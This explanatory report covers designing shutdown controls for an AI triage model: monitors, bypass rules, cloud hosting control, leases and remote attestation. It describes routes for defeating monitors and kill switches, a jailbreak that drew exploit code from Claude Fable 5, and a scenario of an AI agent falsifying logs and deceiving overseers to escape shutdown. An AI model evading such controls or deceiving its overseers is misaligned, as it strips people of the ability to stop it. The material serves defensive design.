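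The trigger's limit is the easiest part to change, because it is a single number. The hospital and the developer should both have to approve any change, each with a key that the other doesn't hold. Two approvals from within the developer offer much less protection, since both people may report to a manager who wants the service to keep running. Joint approval also fails if the hospital and the developer both want to keep the service running. A hospital that has cut its radiologists' hours might gladly agree to a 5% limit, so an outside assessor should see every change and the reason for it.

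The same rule should cover anything that effectively changes the limit. With the CUSUM trigger described earlier, the service stops when the running score reaches 6.90. At a 3% miss rate, the score rises by about 3.3 points in a week of 250 critical scans. If an engineer restarted the monitor every weekend and this reset the score to zero, the trigger would usually not trip, even though the displayed limit had never changed. The monitor should keep its score through a restart, and a reset should need the same two approvals as a new limit.

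For the decision step, the hospital can keep a fingerprint of the approved program and regularly check the running program against it. It also needs rules for a *bypass*, a setting that temporarily prevents the program from stopping the service, for example during maintenance. A one-hour bypass every month makes the function unavailable for 12 hours a year, a probability of about 0.0014, which uses more than a quarter of the hospital's allowance of 0.005. If someone forgets to remove a bypass and it lasts a month, the probability for that year is about 0.08. Every bypass should therefore expire automatically, perhaps after four hours, and the system should log the name of the person who started it. The FBI recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller's key is in the programming position, along with regular audits of the keys. The hospital can similarly show a warning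 on the worklist for as long as a bypass lasts.

Finally, someone could block the stop command or restart the service afterwards. As with cloud outages, the hospital can avoid much of this by putting the last step of the shutdown in its own worklist software. The worklist could accept scores only while it receives a regular signed message from the monitor that all is well. Each message needs a sequence number and a timestamp, or an attacker could record a valid one and send it again later. The host controls the machines that run the model, so stopping the model itself requires other means, such as leases and remote attestation.

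### Where safety and security standards meet

Functional safety standards used to leave deliberate attacks largely to other fields. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a requirement for a security risk assessment of the safety system and every device connected to it. The assessment must describe the threats, the weak points, the likely consequences and any further protection needed, from design through maintenance. A separate clause requires the design to be resilient against the risks the assessment finds.

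The standard refers readers to other documents for the method, but Cusimano and Gale counted 479 pages in those documents and found no concise guidance. They propose a workshop in which operators, engineers, IT staff and safety specialists go through the system part by part. The group considers who might attack each part and what would happen, then rates the harm and the likelihood. The likelihoods are only relative, so the group can conclude that a careless contractor is a bigger threat than a foreign government, but not that an attack will happen once in 50 years. At the triage service, the workshop would need people from the hospital, the developer and the host, because none of them can see all the connections.

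IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, expresses the result as a *security level*. Engineers divide the system into zones, identify the links between them, and set a target level for each. The levels describe the kind of attacker that the protection must withstand:

| Security level | Attacker | Example at the triage service |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident | A technician edits the wrong settings file |
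| SL 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | An employee tries a colleague's password |
| SL 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of such systems and moderate motivation | A criminal group that has studied hospital software |
| SL 4 | An attacker with sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of such systems and high motivation | A state-backed group like the one that US authorities blame for TRITON |

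The security levels (SLs) in IEC 62443 don't correspond to safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 2 function may need SL 4 protection if a capable attacker has a strong reason to disable it, and SL 1 may be enough for a SIL 3 function with no network connection. IEC 62443 also distinguishes the level a product can support from the level the installed system achieves. For example, a safety controller with good security features provides little protection if someone leaves its key in the programming position.

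At the hospital, the monitor and worklist should probably have a higher target level of protection than the model. If someone alters the model, an intact monitor can still detect the extra misses, but a change to the monitor could go unnoticed for months. Even a high target has limited value against the developer if the developer's staff legitimately administer the monitor, because stronger authentication would only confirm that an authorized person had changed the limit. To protect against insiders, the hospital needs to divide authority so that no one company can change the limit alone.

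IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification, applies the same approach to machine safety functions, with countermeasures for authentication, control of use and system integrity. Security and safety engineers still disagree about updates. A security engineer wants to install a patch within days of learning about a weakness, while a safety engineer wants to keep the version that has passed hundreds of drills. A small shutdown program with few network connections and little third-party code needs fewer patches.

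The European Union's Machinery Regulation has similar rules under the heading "Protection against corruption". Manufacturers must identify the software and data on which a machine's compliance with the safety requirements depends, and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties.

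Other provisions of the regulation closely fit the hospital's problems. The manufacturer sets the limits of a safety function during the risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. The control system must keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.

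These rules may not legally bind a service that is not a machine, but they are a useful design guide. The logging rule would need an addition, because the log is kept only to show conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A hospital that wants to read the developer's log would need a contract that gives it that right.

### Loss of signal and denial of service

If the scores stop whenever the monitor's messages stop, nobody can disable the shutdown by cutting a cable. However, an attacker can then easily stop the service by cutting the same cable. Security engineers call this a *denial of service*, an attack that makes a system unavailable without necessarily altering it.

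Plant engineers usually accept the risk of an unnecessary shutdown. A report by the security company Dragos, published by the US Senate Energy Committee, explains that safety controllers are designed to fail safely rather than keep operating, and their outputs may go to a known safe state if they lose power. Control Global's *Secure the SIS* treats excessive false trips as a secondary concern. The TRITON shutdowns fit these priorities, since losing more than a week of production was much better than an explosion.

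The decision is closer for the hospital, because patients wait longer when the AI is off. The hospital has about 33 critical scans a day, and all of those patients lose their priority if the service stops for a day. If it continues without a monitor, most of them keep their priority, but nothing will stop the service if the model starts to miss more scans. The hospital can compromise by letting the service run for a grace period after the last valid message. The table shows what could go wrong if the model failed during that period.

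| Grace period | Extra misses if the rate is 3% | Critical scans at the back of the queue if the model scores every one low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 4 hours | about 0.1 | 5 or 6 |
| 24 hours | about 0.7 | 33 |
| 7 days | about 5 | 230 |
| No limit | 20 a month | 1,000 a month |

Even a grace period of a full day does little harm in an ordinary decline to 3%, which the monitor needs about two weeks to detect anyway. The last column is a better guide to an attack, because someone who sabotaged the model would have good reason to cut off the monitor at the same time. Four hours would be a reasonable grace period. It would cover most dropped connections, and an attacker who wanted to stop the service would have to keep the signal cut for that long while the hospital looked for the fault.

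An alarm should sound as soon as the messages stop, so that radiologists can use the four hours to check for gross sabotage. If 5% of scans are critical and the model were scoring all of them low, a random sample of 60 low-scored scans would have about a 95% chance of including at least one critical scan, compared with about 3% if the model were working properly. Somebody has to read these scans eventually, so the check mainly changes the order of the work.

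An attacker could get around a simple grace period by letting one message through every three hours, which would restart the clock. The hospital should therefore also limit the total time without a signal, for instance to 24 hours in any 30 days. When the connection returns, the monitor must process the reports from the gap, or each interruption would remove some misses from the count.

An immediate stop is justified if the monitor's program no longer matches its approved fingerprint, because someone has already gained access to it and waiting four hours would only help them. A message with an invalid signature should not stop the scores, because anyone who can reach the network might be able to send one. An attacker could then stop the scores without cutting the cable. The worklist should discard forged messages, raise an alarm and keep waiting for a valid one.

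The monitor's location also affects how much an attacker gains. If it runs in the cloud, its messages cross the same internet connection as the scores. Anyone who can cut that connection can already stop the scores, so the loss-of-signal rule adds little risk. But an attacker who can block only the monitor's messages gains a new way to stop the service. If the monitor runs inside the hospital, the attacker has to get into the hospital's network first. That is more secure, but the hospital needs staff who can maintain the monitor.

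Even with these measures, a determined attacker could stop the service, and would probably choose a holiday night with one radiologist on duty. The hospital should plan its fallback for such a night, with people it can call in and occasional drills at awkward hours. After an unexplained stop, it should keep the queue in order of arrival until someone has compared the monitor's program with its fingerprint, checked the log for gaps and run a complete drill. These checks might add an hour or two to the outage, but without them the hospital could restart the service while the attacker still has access.

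## Who can stop a model on someone else's cloud

The hospital can stop its own worklist from using the triage scores, but it can't switch the model off for the 20 other hospital networks that may also be using it. Who can do that depends on who runs the model and whose machines it runs on.

### Four hosting arrangements

A trained model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. There are four common arrangements:

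- The developer rents machines from a host and runs the service itself.
- The developer gives a copy of the model to the host, which runs it as a *managed service* and sells access.
- The deployer licenses the weights and runs them on its own machines or on rented ones.
- The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them. Such a model has *open weights*.

For the triage model, they would work like this:

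| Who runs the model | Who can see the scores | Who can measure the misses | Who can stop the model | What the developer can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on rented machines | Developer and hospital | Hospital, and the developer if it receives the reports | Developer, or the host by shutting down the machines | Stop the model for every hospital |
| Host, as a managed service | Hospital, and the host within its own rules | Hospital | Host | Withhold updates and ask the host to stop |
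| Hospital, with licensed weights | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital, or the host if the machines are rented | Withhold updates and end the licence |
| Anyone, with open weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs a copy and has confirmed diagnoses | Whoever runs each copy, or that copy's host | Withhold new versions |

The hospital can measure the model's misses in every arrangement because it has the radiologists' reports. The host of a managed service handles every score but can't tell which ones were wrong. The developer is most likely to find out why the model got worse, but it doesn't have the scores or control the machines. The networks could detect a decline sooner by pooling their counts, but each would have to agree to send its own.

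If the developer or a single host runs the model, that company can stop it everywhere. If the weights are licensed, all 21 networks would have to stop their own copies, though the developer knows who they are. With open weights, the developer may not know who has a copy.

### Amazon Bedrock's model accounts

Amazon Bedrock is a managed service through which AWS sells access to models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate *model deployment account* for each developer in every region where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into them. The developer can't access the accounts, so it can't see the logs or what customers send and receive.

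If the triage model ran this way, the developer could learn from the hospitals that the miss rate had reached 3% but have no command that would stop the model. One advantage is that a developer that can't enter the account can't quietly replace the model or send test scans to a different version. The hospital would instead have to trust AWS, which also earns money while the service runs.

A customer's *data retention mode* determines what AWS may keep of the inputs and outputs. AWS's *Data retention* lists four modes, from the strictest to the most permissive:

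| Mode | What happens to inputs and outputs |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS keeps nothing |
| `default` | AWS may keep data to prevent abuse, depending on the model |
| `aws_review` | AWS keeps data for models whose developers require human review, and its staff may read it |
| `provider_data_share` | The same as `aws_review`; this older mode also permits sharing with the developer, but AWS does not share anything |

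None of these modes currently lets the developer see anything, but AWS blocks requests from customers whose mode is stricter than the model allows. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, both require `aws_review`. For these two models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a system that stores all traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically. AWS staff may read what the checks flag. An earlier answer in AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* told customers that no human had access to their data.

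Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule to study and counter attempts to get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On Bedrock, Anthropic has to leave this work to AWS. In GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs itself, as GitHub (2026) told customers when it introduced the model.

Stored traffic would do little for the hospital's trigger, because AWS doesn't have the radiologists' reports.

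The retention setting could stop the service by accident. If the triage model required `aws_review` and a hospital administrator changed the setting to `none` to protect patients' privacy, AWS would reject every scan, causing a false trip unrelated to the miss rate. AWS may also suspend a customer that doesn't answer its questions about possible misuse. It emails these questions to the address on the account, so a hospital that never reads that inbox could lose its triage service.

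### Microsoft, Google and a second service on AWS

The same cloud provider can offer a model through services run by different companies. AWS customers can buy Claude models through Amazon Bedrock or the Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says that Anthropic operates the Claude Platform and processes its data outside AWS's boundary. According to AWS, Anthropic manages the usage limits there, while AWS manages them on Bedrock. Anthropic could therefore presumably stop a model on the Claude Platform by itself, but would need AWS's help to stop the same model on Bedrock.

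The two services also use separate pools of computing capacity, according to Anthropic. Many companies would consider it good engineering for their software to switch automatically to one service when the other stops responding, but this would defeat a shutdown that covered only one of them.

Microsoft sells Claude models through its model catalogue, Foundry. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions, one on Microsoft's Azure machines and one on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic operates both. In the Azure version, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure, where Anthropic can review it, so Anthropic can see far more than it can on Bedrock. Customers pay through Microsoft, but Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that runs the model, processes the data and guarantees the level of service.

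Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes a service much like Bedrock for other developers' models in its catalogue. Microsoft runs the model and doesn't share inputs or outputs with the developer, but it may give the developer the customer's contact details and usage volume. A developer that discovered a fault could use those details to warn hospitals, even though it couldn't see their scans. Customers can also run some models on virtual machines they manage, or download them and run them wherever they choose.

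Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* contain less information about who can see what. On 2 June 2026, they announced new documentation on partner-specific terms and on request and response logging for models like Claude Mythos and Opus.

Before it signs a contract, the hospital should find out which company can give the stop command, because it may not be the company named on the invoice.

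### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government order forced Anthropic to stop two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on several clouds at once. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while a small group of partners had access to Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity.

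At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) cites an unnamed source who claimed that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

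The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the model's cloud hosts. They had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities with the jailbreak and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

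Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It disabled both models on its own services, but needed AWS to disable them on Bedrock. AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the notice on an outage-tracking site, says it was posted at 9:26 pm Eastern, four hours and five minutes after the order arrived. AWS may have blocked the models somewhat before or after it posted the notice.

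GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. On Foundry, both models now run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so if that was also true then, Anthropic could have acted without Microsoft. Google's release notes list the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June but not its suspension. Older Claude models remained available on Anthropic's services, Bedrock and Copilot.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were about 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry as quickly as possible. A user test in Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed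 "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock on 1 July.

Stopping the AI within four hours would be fast enough for the hospital's 3% rule, but the fallback would have to last much longer. During a 19-day suspension, the hospital would receive about 630 critical scans, and its radiologists would have to find them all in a queue sorted by arrival time. A department that could manage only a weekend without the AI would struggle by the middle of the first week.

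The suspension was also broader than the order required, because Anthropic couldn't separate the users the order covered from everyone else. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A similar problem could arise in triage. If the model failed only on scans from one portable scanner, a hospital could ignore the scores for those scans in its own worklist, but a host that could only switch the whole model on or off would have to stop it for everyone.

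Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and AWS did what Anthropic asked. Neither company said whether AWS could have refused. AWS had little reason to refuse, since it could keep selling the other Claude models and might otherwise have received an order of its own. The suspension is good evidence that a developer can get a stop request to a willing host on a Friday evening, but we can learn little from it about a host that disputes the request, can't be reached or has lost control of its machines.

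None of this was automatic, because people judged the jailbreak, wrote the order and decided when to lift it. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, so Anthropic began without a clear test to pass. It trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had evaluated the remaining risks before it withdrew the controls, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The hospital and the developer could avoid some of this delay by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify a restart.

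The model's quick return to Bedrock suggests that AWS had blocked access without deleting its copy. Blocking access is enough for the hospital, which wants the scores to stop and may want them back. It would not be enough if the concern were misuse of the weights by the host or theft by someone else.

### Six steps from detection to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, considers how US authorities could handle a much harder case, stopping an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It proposes six escalating steps, with cutting the electricity last because that is the most costly and least precise.

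| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer, deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines that the developer doesn't control |
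| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the company that rents out the data centre space | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
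| 6 | Cut the grid power | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers outside the United States |

A managed service creates the obstacle at step 3. On Bedrock, the developer would have to go directly to the data centre operator, although a cooperative operator can block the model and leave the rest of the data centre running.

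Cutting power to a data centre (step 6) may not shut it down, because data centres have backup generators and batteries. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Even a complete power cut would stop only the copies of the model in that building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to find.

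A capable AI system could cause all six steps of the ladder to fail together. Colgan and colleagues note that it could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring data and compromise the computers that carry out the order. This would be a deliberate common-cause failure, and it is a good reason to reject calculations that treat the failures as unrelated. On that assumption, if each step failed one time in ten, all six would fail together only once in a million times.

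In the main scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a model's weights, fine-tunes the model (trains it further for its own purpose) and runs it as an AI agent for commercial cyber operations. The licence limits what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to control the agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending its operator false logs. Someone could still find the machines, but the developer couldn't stop the software running on them.

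The scenario deliberately excludes two extremes. One is an agent that could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could act, which cutting the power wouldn't stop. The other is a civilisation-wide emergency, in which Colgan and colleagues expect that the legal obstacles might be set aside. They conclude that in the cases between, the realistic way to stop a system against a company's wishes is through the courts. Their definition of loss of control excludes ordinary failures, because the authorities can order the system's owner to act. A triage model that begins to miss more scans is an ordinary failure, so the hospital is unlikely to need anything beyond step 4, but it does need a host that will act promptly.

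### Legal, contractual and technical control

"Control" can mean three things here. *Legal control* is the power of a court or public authority to order a company to stop a model. *Contractual control* is a right under an agreement to have another company stop it. *Technical control* is the ability to stop the model without anyone else's help.

The June suspension probably involved legal, contractual and technical control. The US government had legal control over Anthropic, but neither Anthropic nor AWS said that the government had sent AWS an order. Anthropic then asked AWS to act, perhaps using a contractual right. AWS had technical control over the copies on Bedrock and blocked them.

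If the triage model ran as a managed service, control would be divided like this:

| Party | Legal control | Contractual control | Technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Over companies within its reach, if a law gives it the power | None | None |
| Hospital | None | Whatever the developer or the host has promised it | Its own worklist |
| Developer | None | Whatever the host has promised it | None over the host's copy |
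| Host | None | It may suspend a hospital that breaks its terms | The machines, the permissions and the copy of the model |

A government needs a specific legal power to control a model, and sometimes it only makes a request. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. To stop the triage model, a regulator would need a law that covered it and would have to send the order to a company that could either carry it out or make the host do so.

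A legal order can also end access before the date customers have planned for. AWS's Bedrock documentation page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, gives 9 June 2027, a year after launch, as the earliest retirement date. Customers lost access three days after launch. The hospital could ask for six months' notice of any planned withdrawal, but it would still need a fallback that worked the same evening access ended.

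A developer can use contracts to influence how its model is used on a host's systems. Fable 5.1 is one of what Anthropic calls Covered Models, which have extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers buy them, according to AWS (2026). Anthropic also decides which Bedrock customers can use a Claude model without data retention, even though it can't see the data.

A promise to stop is weaker than a stop command. If the host broke its promise, the hospital could sue, but the patients would already have waited. The reliability calculation also has to include the chance that the host doesn't act. If one stop request in 50 went unanswered overnight, that would add 0.02 to the probability of failure, four times the hospital's whole allowance. The contract should therefore name a deadline and a contact on duty at all hours, and the hospital should include the request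 in its drills. The hospital should also check that its contract is with the host, since a promise from the developer doesn't bind the host.

Software can carry out some contractual promises automatically. When a Bedrock customer's retention mode is too strict for Fable 5, AWS's system rejects the request without anyone contacting AWS. A host could similarly enforce the 3% rule by blocking the triage model as soon as it received a signed stop message from the hospitals' monitor. This would remove the delay, but the host could still change its own software. A developer that wants the power to stop the model against the host's wishes has to arrange this before handing over the weights, for example by making the model depend on a permission that expires.

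## Enforcing a shutdown on a host that is not trusted

An expiring permission has to work on machines whose owner might want to keep the model running. Factory engineers have solved an easier version of this problem, which is how to send safety messages over a network that is not certified for safety.

### The black channel

When someone opens the guard around a press, a sensor sends a message and a controller stops the press. The message often travels over the same network as ordinary production data. Engineers call such a network a *black channel* because they assume nothing about what happens inside it when they argue that the system is safe. The devices at each end check every message, and the press goes to its safe state if a check fails.

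IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024) sets out the errors that can affect a message and the measures against them. At the hospital, the message would be the monitor's regular all-clear to the worklist:

| Check | What it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | A message that arrives twice, out of order or not at all | The network delivers yesterday's all-clear again |
| Time limit | A message that arrives too late | An all-clear sits in a queue for an hour |
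| Identity | A message from the wrong sender | The test system's all-clear reaches the real worklist |
| Checksum | A message that changed on the way | A garbled "stop" reads as "continue" |

Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety* describes FSoE, a protocol for factory networks in which each device has a timer that restarts whenever the device correctly processes a safety message. If the connection drops, or several messages in a row fail the checksum, the timer runs out and the device goes to its safe state and stays there until the safety controller re-establishes the connection. FSoE meets the requirements up to safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

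Engineers usually allot the network 1–2% of the permitted rate of dangerous failures, according to Control Design. A SIL 3 function may fail dangerously up to 10⁻⁷ times an hour, so at 1% the network may contribute up to 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Engineers choose a checksum long enough to meet that limit. A 32-bit checksum would accept about one in four billion randomly scrambled messages.

Most of this also applies to the cloud. Nobody has to certify the internet or the host's network, because a lost or late all-clear leads to the safe state. But a checksum protects only against accidental changes, since anyone who alters a message on purpose can calculate a matching checksum. IEC's standard expressly contains no security requirements. The monitor therefore also has to sign its all-clear.

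The black channel also assumes that the devices at both ends are trustworthy, which signatures don't ensure. The controller that stops a factory press is a certified device, but the program that has to stop a model in the cloud runs on the host's machine, and the host could edit it to ignore every message.

### Encrypted weights under a lease

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is meant to prevent that edit. It is a processor mode that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the host's own software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the version made by the chip company AMD. The processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with a key that the host's software never receives, and it detects any attempt to alter that memory. It also provides *remote attestation*, which means it signs a statement of which software it is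 running, and someone elsewhere can check that statement.

Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021), in *T-Lease*, define a *lease* as a permission to use a resource for a limited time. The granter issues it, and the holder has to renew it when it runs out. A TEE and a lease could together control the triage model like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before delivering them to the host. It gives the key to an outside party, here called the key service, which the hospitals might run jointly.
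2. The host starts a virtual machine from an approved software image. The image contains the program that runs the model, the monitor and a lease check. As the machine starts, a security processor on the chip calculates a fingerprint of the image, called the *measurement*.
3. The virtual machine checks the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic. As *PAL\*M* (2026) explains, it must first obtain a signed token from the GPU to confirm how the GPU is configured.
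4. The chip signs a report that includes the measurement. The key service checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates, and the measurement against its list of approved images.
5. The key service sends the key in a form that only the attested program can read, together with a lease.
6. The program decrypts the weights and checks the lease before it returns each score.
7. The hospitals send signed radiologists' reports to the monitor, which updates its running score. Each renewal request includes that score. Once the score reaches the limit of 6.90, the key service refuses to renew, and when the lease runs out the program stops and erases the weights.

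Chips that can do this are already commercially available. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Intel and Nvidia hardware that together protect the weights in the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

Once the program has decrypted the weights, withholding the key does not by itself stop the service, because the program no longer needs the key. The lease works because the approved program stops when the lease expires and because the hardware prevents the host from replacing that program. If either condition fails, the service can run indefinitely without a renewal.

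If both hold, the shutdown works without any action by the host. When the lease runs out, the model stops by default, even if the host has ignored every stop request.

Asad and colleagues stress that AMD's design doesn't guarantee availability, since the host can always pause or end a virtual machine. This is a minor weakness for a shutdown function, because the host can use that power only to stop a service that should be running.

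The host could still block the radiologists' reports, so that no new misses reach the monitor. The hospitals should therefore number their reports and tell the key service directly how many they have sent. If the monitor has received fewer, the key service doesn't renew the lease. A hospital with enough technical staff could avoid this problem by running the monitor itself and leaving only the lease check in the host's cloud.

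### The timing of a ten-minute lease

Suppose each lease lasts ten minutes and the program requests a new one every minute. In the worst case, the trigger trips just after the key service approves a renewal, and the triage service runs for another ten minutes.

That limit depends on when the program starts counting. If it counted from when the reply arrived, the host could withhold the reply for five minutes and extend the delay to 15 minutes. Trach and colleagues require the granter's record of the lease to cover the whole period during which the holder treats it as valid. The program can meet this requirement by counting from when it sent the request.

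A fifteen-minute network outage between the host and the key service always causes a false trip, because it is longer than the lease. The last renewal came up to a minute before the outage began, so the scores stop nine to ten minutes into it. The program keeps asking every minute and gets a renewal within a minute of the network's return. The scores are off for about six minutes in all. For a lease of length L, a renewal request every r minutes and an outage of length D:

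longest delay after a trip = L

longest outage without a false trip = L − r

time off in a longer outage ≈ D − L + r

A longer lease makes false trips rarer, but it also lets the service run for longer after a real trip. The table assumes ten renewal requests per lease and covers one hospital network with 1,000 critical scans a month.

| Lease | Extra misses before the stop, at a 3% rate | Critical scans at the back of the queue if the model scores every one low | Longest outage without a false trip |
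|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | under 0.01 | about 0.2 | 9 minutes |
| 1 hour | about 0.03 | 1 or 2 | 54 minutes |
| 4 hours | about 0.1 | 5 or 6 | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| 24 hours | about 0.7 | 33 | 21 hours 36 minutes |

A four-hour lease would be short enough for the 3% rule, and it would match the grace period in the hospital's own worklist. Even if all 21 hospital networks shared the model, a four-hour lease would add only two or three misses in total. A ten-minute lease would better suit a faster hazard, such as an AI agent that has started breaking into other companies' computers.

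With one fifteen-minute outage a month, the ten-minute lease would produce 12 false trips and 72 minutes without scores a year. The time without scores would be higher if the program erased the weights each time, because it would have to repeat the attestation and reload the model. The program could instead keep the weights for an hour after the lease expires but return no scores during that time.

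An outage at the key service is worse because it stops all 21 networks at once. If the key service had used ten-minute leases and depended on AWS credentials in Northern Virginia, the October 2025 outage could have stopped the scores for more than an hour.

The host may also control the clock that the program uses to time its lease. If the clock runs at half speed, a ten-minute lease lasts twenty minutes. Trach and colleagues consider reading the time from a separate security chip, but the host can delay the reply, and each reading takes 50 to 600 milliseconds. Their design instead relies on the processor's counter, but only for periods when the host hasn't interrupted the program. It also checks the counter's speed against an instruction whose duration the host can't control. In most of their tests, the timer slowed programs by no more than 5%.

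That design was for an older kind of TEE. According to *TriHaRd* (2025), Intel's and AMD's current TEEs protect the clock even if the host's hypervisor is malicious. They also contain more code that users have to trust, which makes them harder to audit. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) suggests checking an external time source as a fallback, at every clock reading if necessary. This would probably slow a busy database too much, but it would be more practical for a service that processes hospital scans, since one hospital network sends a scan only about every two minutes.

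The host could also pause the program just after a lease check and resume it an hour later, which would release one score after the lease had expired. The time limit from the black channel helps here, because the hospital can reject any score that takes more than a few minutes to arrive.

### What attestation proves

Attestation answers a narrow question about how a program started, and the key service needs other evidence for everything else.

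| Claim | Does attestation prove it? | What else the key service needs |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip signed the report | Yes, unless someone has stolen a signing key | The chipmaker's list of revoked keys |
| The virtual machine started from the approved image | Yes, on the same condition | Nothing |
| The program loaded the approved weights | Only if the measured program checks their fingerprint | An image that includes this check |
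| The program works correctly | No | Code review and drills |
| The machine is in a particular place or belongs to a particular company | No | Ownership certificates and inspections |
| The radiologists' reports are true | No | Audits |
| No other copy of the model exists | No | Control over every earlier delivery |

Asad and colleagues explain that a measurement identifies software but does not show how it behaves. A chip will sign a valid report for an image with a hidden back door, so somebody has to review the image before adding its measurement to the approved list. The measurement also describes the software only as it was at startup, so the original report remains valid even if an attacker later takes over the program through a bug.

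Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that ordinary attestation doesn't show who has the machine. An attacker could start the approved program on a computer at home, obtain a genuine report from its chip, and pass the computer off as part of a well-guarded data centre. To prevent this, Sakurai proposes that the data centre's owner sign a certificate for each chip's unique identifier. The key service then checks that the chip in the report has such a certificate, which adds only about five milliseconds to attestation. Intel has proposed a similar certificate for its own chips, and AMD can issue signing keys that identify a particular cloud provider.

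These certificates name an owner but not an address, and a large host has data centres in many countries. They also depend on the honesty of the company that signs them. Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the organisation's machines, so the method protects against an outsider who impersonates the host, but not against the host itself.

Attestation can't establish whether the data are true either. The hospital's signature prevents the host from forging a radiologist's report, but only audits can show whether the report is right.

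Earlier copies are the hardest problem, because encryption protects only the copies that the developer encrypts. If the host received unencrypted weights last year, it can run them without a lease. For the same reason, a lease is no use for a model with open weights. The hospital can at least keep its own scans away from an unencrypted copy by encrypting them so that only the attested program can read them. Stopping other people from using the copy is much harder. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, write that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once malicious actors or the public have them.

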